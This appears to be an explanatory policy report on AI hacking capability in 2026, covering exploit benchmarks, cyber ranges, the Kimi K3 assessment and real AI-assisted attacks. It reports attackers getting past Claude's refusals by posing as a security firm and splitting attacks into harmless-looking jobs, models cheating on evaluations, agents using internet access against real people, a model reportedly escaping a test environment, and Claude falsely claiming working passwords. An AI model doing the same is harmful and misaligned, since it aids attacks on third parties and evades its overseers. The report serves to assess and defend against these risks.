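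ExploitBench gives the model a description of the vulnerability and the published patch, so it barely measures the ability to find vulnerabilities. V8's normal defences stay switched on. A program grades each submission using secret values that change every time, so a model cannot pass by guessing or claiming success. Each model gets 300 turns, each consisting of one round of reasoning and one tool use. Lee and Brumley preferred this to a limit in dollars or hours because prices and server speeds vary between companies for reasons unrelated to the models' skill.

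Eight models then available to the public routinely reached the faulty code and triggered crashes, but only GPT-5.5 went on to run its own code, and it did so on just one of the 41 weaknesses and only with OpenAI's own agent software. Mythos Preview, which was not publicly available, ran its own code on 18. With occasional hints, Mythos Preview succeeded on 21 and GPT-5.5 on two, according to The Decoder. A test that counted a crash as success would have made the public models look much closer to Mythos Preview than they were.

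The choice of weaknesses in a test can also distort the score. In Anthropic's own test on the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview built a working exploit in 72 per cent of attempts. Critics pointed out that nearly all of these successes used the same two weaknesses, and that the rate fell to 4.4 per cent once those were removed. An attacker needs only one working exploit, so the higher figure is a fair guide to the danger until those two weaknesses are repaired. The lower figure is a better guide to how the model would do after that.

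ExploitBench is less open to this criticism because it assigns the weaknesses one at a time. Removing two that Mythos Preview exploited would lower its score only from 18 of 41 (44 per cent) to 16 of 39 (41 per cent). Lee and Brumley chose weaknesses that were known or strongly suspected to be exploitable, but ExploitGym, a larger benchmark with 898 weaknesses, includes many that may not be. Its creators told Epoch AI that 60 to 70 per cent probably are exploitable, so Epoch AI treats 65 per cent as the maximum score, which turns a raw score of 39 per cent into 60 per cent.

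ExploitBench, which Lee and Brumley published in May 2026, distinguished between the best models for only a few months. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scored 100 per cent on it. OpenAI's previous model had scored 78.5 per cent.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale because it considered the model's hacking ability too dangerous. It gave access to selected organisations so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software before others had a similar model. Anthropic backed this programme, Project Glasswing, with up to $100 million in usage credits.

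Anthropic said that Mythos Preview was a leap both in finding weaknesses and in exploiting them. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 had scored about as well on several hacking tests and that its public launch had not caused a catastrophe. In June Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and reached different conclusions about finding weaknesses and about exploiting them.

For exploit building, Epoch AI modified the method behind its general Capabilities Index to combine about fifteen benchmarks into a hacking index, the Cyber-ECI. It then compared each model with a straight line fitted to progress since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line (90 per cent interval: 3 to 13 months), reaching in April the level expected in November on that trend. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

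Some of the published results behind the sceptics' view compared GPT-5.5 with an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a copy saved partway through development), and the two were close. The version that Glasswing's participants received in April was much stronger. Several benchmarks in the early comparisons were also saturated, with the best models already near the maximum score. ExploitBench and ExploitGym still had room for higher scores in June, and Mythos Preview was clearly ahead of GPT-5.5 on both.

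The evidence on finding vulnerabilities was much harder to interpret. Epoch AI found that 21 well-known organisations publicly recorded 142 per cent more serious vulnerabilities in April than the 2025 average, and 262 per cent more in May. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, judged Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no new kinds of vulnerability. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks.

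Glasswing also gave participants a great deal of money to spend on searching, and OpenAI was funding a similar programme. If discoveries grow in proportion to spending, organisations could have produced the whole 262 per cent rise by searching 3.6 times as much with an older model. They would have needed to search even more if the easy weaknesses ran out first. Measuring the gain from Mythos Preview itself would require running the old and new models on the same software with the same budget, and Epoch AI found no public comparison of this kind.

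There is also some evidence that earlier models were already good at finding vulnerabilities. AISLE, a security start-up, claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic used to advertise Mythos Preview. This is only modest support, because recognising a vulnerability once someone has narrowed the search to the right code is easier than finding one.

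The most disappointing result came from curl, a widely used data-transfer program whose maintainers had already scanned it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities in it, of which only one was real, and that one was of low severity. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this result as a sign that older models had already found nearly everything Mythos Preview could find. But curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world and may have had few vulnerabilities left, in which case even a far better model would have found little.

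Mythos Preview probably did help with sorting real weaknesses from false alarms. Despite the four errors, curl's maintainers remarked that there were few false reports, and so did the internet company Cloudflare. Epoch AI attributes this partly to exploit building, since exploiting a suspected weakness shows that it exists. If an engineer spends an hour checking each report, raising the share of real ones from one in five to four in five would cut the time needed to confirm a weakness from five hours to an hour and a quarter, on average.

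Epoch AI concluded that wide access to such models would force organisations to install patches much faster or suffer more successful attacks. In this case, the exploit results gave officials a better warning than the more dramatic surge in recorded vulnerabilities, because the surge reflected how hard companies were looking as well as how good the model was.

### Cyber ranges

Even an expert-level task tests only one skill, whereas a real intruder has to combine dozens of steps and recover from mistakes. A cyber range tests whether a model can do this on a simulated network. UK AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers in four separate parts of a company network. A full takeover requires 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and works alone.

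Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the range. In the results that UK AISI published in April, it did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. UK AISI then received a newer checkpoint, which completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a range that simulates industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier checkpoint had failed on Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial systems.

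Chance has a large influence on results from ten attempts. At the 95 per cent confidence level, 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate from 7 to 65 per cent, and 6 in 10 with a rate from 26 to 88 per cent. The doubling between the two checkpoints could therefore be luck, although the newer one's success on Cooling Tower suggests a real improvement. The average number of steps is a steadier measure because it also includes failed attempts.

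UK AISI had planted a route to full control in its range The Last Ones, so a model only had to find it. Its next ranges were harder. UK AISI planted no route in Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive research. It worked with the security firm SpecterOps, followed many standard defensive practices and had Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) review the design. The work took five months.

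On 1 December, UK AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy the first time it used the test. Constantin (2026) gives the typical time and cost of each solution in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Completed attempts that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
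| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Success rates no longer distinguish the two Astra models, but GPT-6.2 Astra was nearly three times as fast and cost well under half as much. Time and cost can still be used to measure progress after a range is saturated. They also matter to an attacker, who at $168 per network could try many more networks than a team of human experts could. UK AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The NCSC published a response on the same day, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, addressed to organisations of all kinds.

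A set-up mistake made Zero Energy easier than intended by giving the models more access to internal systems than UK AISI had planned, though no login details. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), UK AISI treats the result as showing what an intruder could do after gaining a foothold, and plans to test entry from outside separately. The methods are still strong evidence of skill, because the models formed and tested their own theories about the network and built tools as they went. UK AISI had not seen this on its ranges before.

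### Tests on real software

Security company Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark tests models on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, without planted weaknesses. The model receives a goal and has to work out how to reach it. Some goals require it to discover a zero-day, a weakness that the product's maker does not yet know about. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra met 86 of 226 goals, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

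| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular's difficulty labels are predictions, and they are a poor guide to how models perform, since both models did better on goals labelled hard than on those labelled medium. An official should be cautious about a claim that a model has passed "hard" tests unless the tester has checked the label against results.

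FrontierCyber supplies some of the evidence on finding weaknesses that Epoch AI lacked in June. GPT-6 Astra discovered several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, including one in a widely used database system and one in a common browser. Irregular also found that, assuming the same price per token, successful attempts cost substantially less than with the older model, so higher spending probably doesn't explain the gain. Irregular did this work with OpenAI, which had an interest in showing that its testing was thorough. But OpenAI had little to gain from exaggerating how dangerous its product was, except perhaps with customers who buy it for security work.

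CyScenarioBench, another of Irregular's tests, resembles a cyber range and requires a model to complete an attack from beginning to end. Irregular told Epoch AI that scores on it published by different laboratories are comparable.

| Model | Average success on CyScenarioBench |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 27% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 29.2% |
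| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 36.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 59% |

GPT-5.6 Sol almost matched Mythos Preview on this test, and OpenAI released it in July, three months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra scored twice as high. Anthropic's restriction therefore delayed general access to that level of ability only briefly, although OpenAI's safeguards limited what its customers could do with it.

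### How far behind open-weight models are

Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can remove safeguards of that kind. The delay before an open-weight model reaches a given level of capability is therefore the time defenders have to prepare. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates the delay at four to seven months. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, UK AISI had measured a delay of six to ten months.

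The shorter figure comes from the graded tasks, where Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well at all four levels as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. CAISI had also found the two models about equal at hacking in its own tests. The longer figure comes from The Last Ones, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

DeepSeek V4 Pro shows the same pattern more strongly. It matched a model five months older on the graded tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best model of its time. UK AISI gives ranges such as The Last Ones less weight because it has few of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task.

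The open models were far cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run of 100 million tokens on a range cost:

- about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6
- about $46 with GLM-5.2
- $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro

On graded tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the same comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. UK AISI ran the open models on other companies' servers, so its actual costs may have differed.

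For the price of one run with Opus, an attacker could make 71 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. If each run had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, at least one of the 71 would succeed about half the time (1 − 0.99⁷¹ = 0.51). But if every run got stuck at the same step, the extra attempts would not help. On a defended network, failed attempts might also alert the defenders. Low prices help an attacker most with short tasks against many weak targets, where the open models were also closest to the frontier.

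The July study covered models that matched the frontier of February 2026, before the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in the spring. UK AISI warned that open-weight models might not repeat that jump on the same schedule. The study had not yet included Moonshot's Kimi K3, which UK AISI and CAISI assessed jointly in a separate report, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

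By December the jump in capability had reached open-weight models. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new ranges with stronger security than the old ones. Neither model completed UK AISI's hardest range. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November, so the delay was four or five months and the gap between closed and open-weight models had stayed roughly the same.

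Mythos 5 is modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, which suggests that Project Glasswing's participants had about seven months, from April to November, before anyone could download a model of similar ability. The forecast for Chinese models on Epoch AI's general index implies a longer period of 11 months, but a forecast of overall ability may not hold for hacking.

### Which way the test conditions bias the results

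Some conditions in these tests make models look more dangerous than they would be in practice, and others make them look less dangerous.

| Condition | Effect on the result |
|---|---|
| No active defenders | Too high for a well-defended target |
| An attack path placed there on purpose | Too high |
| A start inside the network | Too high for an attack from outside |
| Cheating that testers miss | Usually too high |
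| Saturated tests | Too low for the best models, and gaps look too small |
| Weak elicitation | Too low |
| No internet access | Too low |
| Safeguards switched off | Too high for ordinary users, about right for anyone who can avoid the safeguards |

The lack of defenders is probably the most important reason these tests overstate what models can do. Zero Energy had automatic security controls but no staff watching the network and responding. The Last Ones also lacked most defensive tools, and it did not penalise a model for setting off an alert. Irregular's results suggest that this matters. GPT-6 Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at breaking in, but hardly better at avoiding detection, succeeding at 52 per cent of Irregular's evasion tasks compared with 51 per cent. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

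Many real targets are not hardened. A hospital or a small supplier may have nobody watching its network at night, so a test without defenders is fairly realistic for them. It is least realistic for the targets that matter most to national security, such as military networks, where staff watch for intrusions.

Tests can also understate a model's capability if evaluators put too little effort into elicitation, which means drawing out its best performance. In the April tests, Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and UK AISI expected it to go further with more. A state attacking a valuable target would not stop at that limit. UK AISI has since found that raising such limits changes the difficulty of the tasks agents can solve and how fast the frontier appears to move, according to a research summary on its blog. A failure is therefore weaker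 evidence than a success. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but UK AISI noted that more time, more tokens or different prompting might have changed the result.

Weak elicitation can also distort comparisons between countries. UK AISI made no special effort to elicit the best performance from GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4 Pro, and said this probably led it to underestimate them slightly. If American companies help testers set up their models and Chinese companies do not, the measured gap between the two countries' models will be too wide.

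Safety precautions have made some tests less realistic. UK AISI once gave agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, but in August 2026 it disclosed that a few agents had used it to act against real people and organisations. It paused its riskiest tests and resumed most of them around the start of October with tighter controls, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The models that solved Zero Energy had no internet access, so they could not look up documentation or download tools, and UK AISI considers the results a lower bound on the models' capability.

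Cheating is harder to correct for. UK AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. A model that reaches the answer by a route the testers did not intend may get credit for a skill it never used. Testers can catch some cheating by reading records of what the model did, but those records are very long for a 15-hour attack.

UK AISI switched off the models' hacking safeguards for the Zero Energy test, so the scores overstate what an ordinary customer could do. OpenAI says that in its tests of attempts to bypass those safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's refusal rate, a user making ten independent attempts would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰), although OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky. These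 measures would not restrain a state that had stolen the model's weights or obtained an unrestricted version, so the scores without safeguards are the right ones for comparing what two states could do.

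## Kimi K3, a model that led a leaderboard and lagged in hacking tests

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Within a day it led the Frontend Code Arena, a leaderboard based on blind comparisons of front-end code, the part of a website or app that users see. A week later the British and American governments published results from hacking tests that put K3 far behind the best American models. People in Washington used both results to argue about how worried the United States should be.

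K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the front-end comparisons and placed above Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's general text ranking, at roughly 40 per cent lower cost, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*. David Sacks had by then dropped his title as President Trump's AI adviser but still co-chaired the president's council on science and technology. He noted that no Chinese model had led the Frontend Code Arena before, and wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race." He blamed bans on new data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release.

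The ranking gives this argument little support. Approval before release was still only a proposal, so it cannot have held back the American models that K3 beat. Sacks was mainly warning about the future, and K3's ranking shows at most that the United States had lost its lead in one kind of coding. Axios points out that he had recommended the same light regulation for years.

Other commentators used K3's success to support different policies. *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the investor Vinod Khosla blamed American immigration policy. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, asked what American companies were getting for about $1 trillion of investment when China was spending far less, and wanted Congress to investigate. A leaderboard position cannot settle which of them was right, because it does not show why a model does well.

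The ranking shows that K3 was a serious commercial competitor. Web developers buy models for front-end work, and at 40 per cent lower cost the same budget pays for two-thirds more of it. But front-end code is unusually easy to judge by eye, and a visitor can see which page looks better but not whether the code behind it is secure. GLM-5.2 had already fallen short of its developer's coding claims in CAISI's private software test.

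### The joint assessment

UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot posted the model's weights. They tested it on ExploitBench, in which a model builds exploits for known weaknesses in the Chrome browser, and The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
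| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model ran its own code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Steps reached in The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3's ExploitBench score came entirely from the earlier stages of building an exploit, such as triggering a crash. On the simulated network, K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. The other nine ended at about step 15 on average ((170 − 32)/9). Four publicly released closed models had already completed the network, and the best two did so in six and seven of ten attempts.

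The assessment also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or attack the network. NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone told it to and gave it a way into the network.

These results rest on little testing. The institutes ran only a selection of their hacking tests because of how K3 was hosted, and CAISI's overall hacking score for K3 comes from ExploitBench alone. The other models' scores draw on more tests, so K3's score has a wider margin of error. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from 0.3 to 45 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The 41 failures to run code are more informative, since they make a true rate above about 9 per cent unlikely on tasks of this kind.

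The institutes also stopped each attempt on the network at 100 million tokens. A model that writes long reasoning before each step reaches that limit sooner, even if it would eventually have got through the network. An equal token limit also does not account for price. If K3 cost 40 per cent less per token than an American competitor, an attacker could buy about 167 million K3 tokens for the price of 100 million of the competitor's. More tokens might have taken K3 further, unless it was stuck.

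Shen (2026) notes in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the American models that averaged 76.2 per cent are unnamed. That makes it hard to tell how old they were, and therefore how many months behind K3 was.

### How far behind K3 was

Earlier results on the same tests allow a rough comparison. K3 completed 17 steps on The Last Ones, slightly more than Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 under the same token limit. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 five months before K3 came out.

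The ExploitBench results are similar. K3 failed to run its own code there in July, which would have been normal in the spring, when almost no public model could do so.

A lag of about five months is close to scaling01's estimate for K3 from general tests, so K3 does not seem to have been unusually far behind in hacking. The difference in scores was large because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which came after the models that K3 resembled, had made a big jump in the spring.

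Chris McGuire, interviewed for the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, contrasted the assessment with Moonshot's claim that K3 was comparable to the best American models. He still thought K3 was probably the most capable Chinese model and the best open-weight one. The assessment supports both points. The United States had a clear lead in cyberattack, and the best open-weight model had improved from 11 steps to 17 in the month since GLM-5.2.

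### Distillation as an explanation

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a reason why K3 did better on general tests than on hacking. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling K3 from the best answers of Anthropic's Fable and of having access to advanced Nvidia chips under export controls. Anthropic blocks requests for advanced attacks, so Fable's answers would contain plenty of programming but few exploits, and a model trained on them could learn to build web pages without learning to break into browsers.

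If this is right, blocking dangerous answers also slows the spread of hacking skills to rival developers, which would be a substantial benefit of safeguards. But the scores alone are weak evidence for this explanation. Kimi K2 Thinking was already strong at mathematics and weak at hacking in November 2025, before Fable existed, so distilling Fable cannot be the whole explanation, although Moonshot could have used answers from earlier American models. Moonshot may also have put more effort into the coding and office work that its customers pay for.

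### Tests after the weights were released

Moonshot posted the weights on 27 July under a custom licence that lets other companies run K3 on their own machines instead of Moonshot's servers, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Irregular ran three sets of tests on its own copy of K3 and describes them in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

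K3 did well on short technical tasks, including some browser attacks and some tasks that required taking over several computers in turn. It was also the first open-weight model that Irregular had seen complete a challenge in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. Every publicly tested model had scored zero on that benchmark at the end of 2025, and closed models began to solve challenges in early 2026, so K3's result again suggests a lag of roughly half a year. In FrontierCyber, which uses real products without planted weaknesses, K3 made progress but met none of the goals.

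Irregular thinks K3's remaining weakness is less a lack of basic security knowledge than a lack of reliability over long attacks. K3 might lose track of a plan or spend too long on a failed approach. This counts somewhat against the distillation theory, which implies that K3 lacked specialised knowledge of exploits. It also means Moonshot could improve K3's hacking without teaching it much about hacking, since any training that makes a model more reliable on long tasks should help.

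Moonshot's next model seems to fit this. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot trained K3.1 Pro across hundreds of fields with much more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot also measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. It announced the reduction on 24 October amid growing fear of AI-powered hacking, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Even so, K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 on UK AISI's new ranges.

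Moonshot may well have succeeded in making the model worse at writing exploits. A model can lose some of that skill and still be good at carrying out a whole attack, because an intruder can often get through a network with stolen passwords and known methods. The reduction also makes it harder for officials to compare countries, since a low score on an exploit test may reflect a developer's decision as well as a lack of skill. Moonshot may still have the version from before the reduction, in which case the public model's score would understate what a Chinese company could supply to its government.

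### How Washington used the results

On 29 July, Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI. Cotton (2026) accepted that the United States led in the most advanced closed models but worried that American companies were relying more and more on Chinese models. A wider US lead in hacking tests would not address that, because companies choose models for price and convenience as well as capability.

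Two weeks later Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, also wrote to Lutnick. Khanna (2026) cited the joint assessment's finding on safeguards but left out K3's low scores. He also cited reports that K3 had escaped from another tester's closed environment in August and reached the open internet. He used these points to argue that CAISI urgently needed a permanent director. One director had been forced out within days in April, and the next had resigned in July.

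Sacks, Cotton and Khanna each picked the evidence about K3 that suited the policy they wanted. None of them had to misstate a result, because the results concerned different things. The leaderboard measured how well K3 competed for customers, and the comparison with American models measured how far it trailed them in hacking. The finding on safeguards and the successful run on the simulated network concerned what an attacker could do with a free copy.

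K3 could be useful to an attacker even if other models are better at hacking. With a 10 per cent chance of success per attempt, seven independent attempts at weakly defended networks would give a 52 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52). The American models were much better at this work, but CAISI and UK AISI had tested them with their safeguards off. K3 could be more useful to a criminal who can't get past those safeguards. UK AISI also warns that once developers release a model's weights, they can no longer monitor its use, ban users or withdraw it.

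The release was therefore weak evidence about the balance between the United States and China. Both governments could download K3, and the American government already had access to stronger models. People who previously had no access to such models gained the most, while hospitals and small companies in both countries became easier to attack.

Treating K3 as a security threat leads to different policies from treating it as a competitor. TechCentral.ie's *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) describes lobbyists who wanted Washington to treat Chinese open models as a security threat. But American regulators cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing weights. A ban on using them in the United States would mainly affect law-abiding firms, and would protect American developers' sales more than anyone's network. Fixing known weaknesses faster would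 help against K3 and every later model, from any country.

Even the commercial contest is harder to judge than the leaderboard suggests. Chinese laboratories are short of chips, and an analyst quoted in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* argues that open weights let them use computing power that other companies have already paid for. The analyst expected large hosting platforms such as the American company Databricks to offer K3. In 2025, Sacks had proposed judging the race by American technology's share of global compute. A customer running K3 on American chips would count towards an American victory by that test, even though Sacks now cited the model as a sign of defeat.

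Officials also depend on the government to publish results such as the joint assessment. Khanna cited press reports that CAISI was prevented from publishing some of its assessments, and he asked Lutnick to explain why. If an administration can withhold results that do not suit it, the published ones may overstate the American lead, even if CAISI ran every test properly.

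## Attacks, discoveries and military use outside the laboratory

A successful attack on a defended network is stronger evidence of ability than a result like Kimi K3's on an undefended test range, but it is harder to interpret. A real attack happens once, so investigators can't compare two models on the same task as testers can, and they seldom know how the attack would have gone without AI.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

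In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group got into "a handful" of them.

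The operators told Claude they worked for a legitimate security firm testing defences. Their software split each attack into small jobs that looked harmless on their own and gave them to many copies of Claude. The copies mapped the target's network, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords on one system after another and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. People stepped in mainly to approve the next stage. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work.

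Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. If people did only the remaining 10 to 20 per cent, and their time was the only limit, the same team could run five to ten times as many operations. But the operators had to spend some of their time checking Claude's results, because it claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries.

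Some security experts doubt the estimate, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. Even if it is right, it measures labour saved, and the attacks may have been no more successful than without AI. The group relied mostly on open-source programs that security testers already use, and nobody knows how many of the 30 targets a human team would have broken into. Outsiders also depend on Anthropic's own records. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attack methods, lists the campaign but describes the group more cautiously, as likely linked to China.

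### The 2026 cases

A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described a larger set of cases, covering December 2025 to August 2026. The most elaborate involved a group that matches Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments link to Russian intelligence. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Attackers normally have to build a new version of their malware once security products detect it. This group had AI agents watch for detections, then rewrite and rebuild the malware until the products no longer recognised it. The group stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system, the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts, and more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority.

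Criminals gained speed in the same way. Anthropic linked several operators to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. One of them used AI agents for nearly all the work. This operator broke into a software supplier and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In about 34 hours, the operator also copied more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, the digital keys that let a program into an account, from more than 40 companies.

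CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes two more of Anthropic's cases. A lone activist used stolen access to Claude to attack European political parties. Two Chinese undergraduates ran a system that searched for weaknesses around the clock and produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Some of these may be false alarms, as happened with curl.

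CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* describes another case, in which a single operator used Claude Code and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026 but still directed every stage. Claude at first refused to help, but within 40 minutes the operator had bypassed its safeguards and begun a live attack.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face without anyone intending it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). This accident is in one respect better evidence of the models' ability than a deliberate attack would be, because no skilled human hacker was directing them.

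Most of these cases are known only because an AI company was monitoring its own customers. Anthropic found no hacking campaigns that used its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Its safeguards may have worked, or the most capable attackers may have used something else, such as an open-weight model that no company can monitor. Anthropic describes its published cases as the most notable, so they are a poor guide to how common each kind of misuse is.

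Larger samples have the same problem. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used AI to write malware and other attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). But the sample includes only accounts Anthropic caught, and state hackers are probably harder to catch than amateurs.

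CSIS cites a count by the security company CrowdStrike, which found 89 per cent more attacks by AI-enabled adversaries in 2025 than in 2024. This number would have risen even if AI had made no difference to any attack, because more people, including attackers, now use AI.

### What AI contributed to the Binance theft

Anthropic tries to estimate uplift, which it defines as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than they would have without it. It looks at the speed, scale and depth of the attack. This is difficult because investigators have to guess what the attack would have achieved without AI.

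In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea, The Record reported. Binance's investigators described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of Binance's own AI tools, according to Futurism. Ori Segal, a security executive, told The Jerusalem Post that the hijacking was the only new step and that the others needed no AI.

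The whole theft depended on AI if the hijacked tool was the only way to reach the money, but if the hackers had other routes, AI may have saved them only some time. Earlier thefts make the second possibility plausible. In February 2025, according to the FBI, the same North Korean group stole about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, with no known help from AI. The Binance theft was about four times as large, but the amount a thief can take also depends on how much money the victim keeps within reach. The $6.3 billion total therefore mostly reflects the size of Binance and is a poor measure of the damage done by AI.

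AI also makes it harder to tell who is responsible for an attack. Investigators used to treat sophisticated methods as a sign that a state was involved, but Anthropic thinks they no longer can. CSIS adds that AI-written code and messages lack the habits and language errors that help analysts identify a group. So as AI spreads, governments may record more serious attacks but know less about which came from a rival state.

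### The December 2026 cryptography findings

Cryptography protects secrets and proves who sent a message by relying on mathematical problems that are very hard to solve without a key. Anyone who finds a good enough shortcut can read the messages or forge the signatures. Large quantum computers would break some methods now in use this way, so NIST has approved replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, that rely on different mathematical problems.

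AI models had already found smaller shortcuts. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how the company's researchers had used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method, and to improve an attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither result affected systems in use. On 30 November, Anthropic published another result, a theoretical attack on the new standards using a quantum computer.

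Two days later, the National Security Agency (NSA, 2026), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, told operators of the most sensitive US networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use". It did not name the companies or the systems, so readers could not tell whether it meant Anthropic's new paper.

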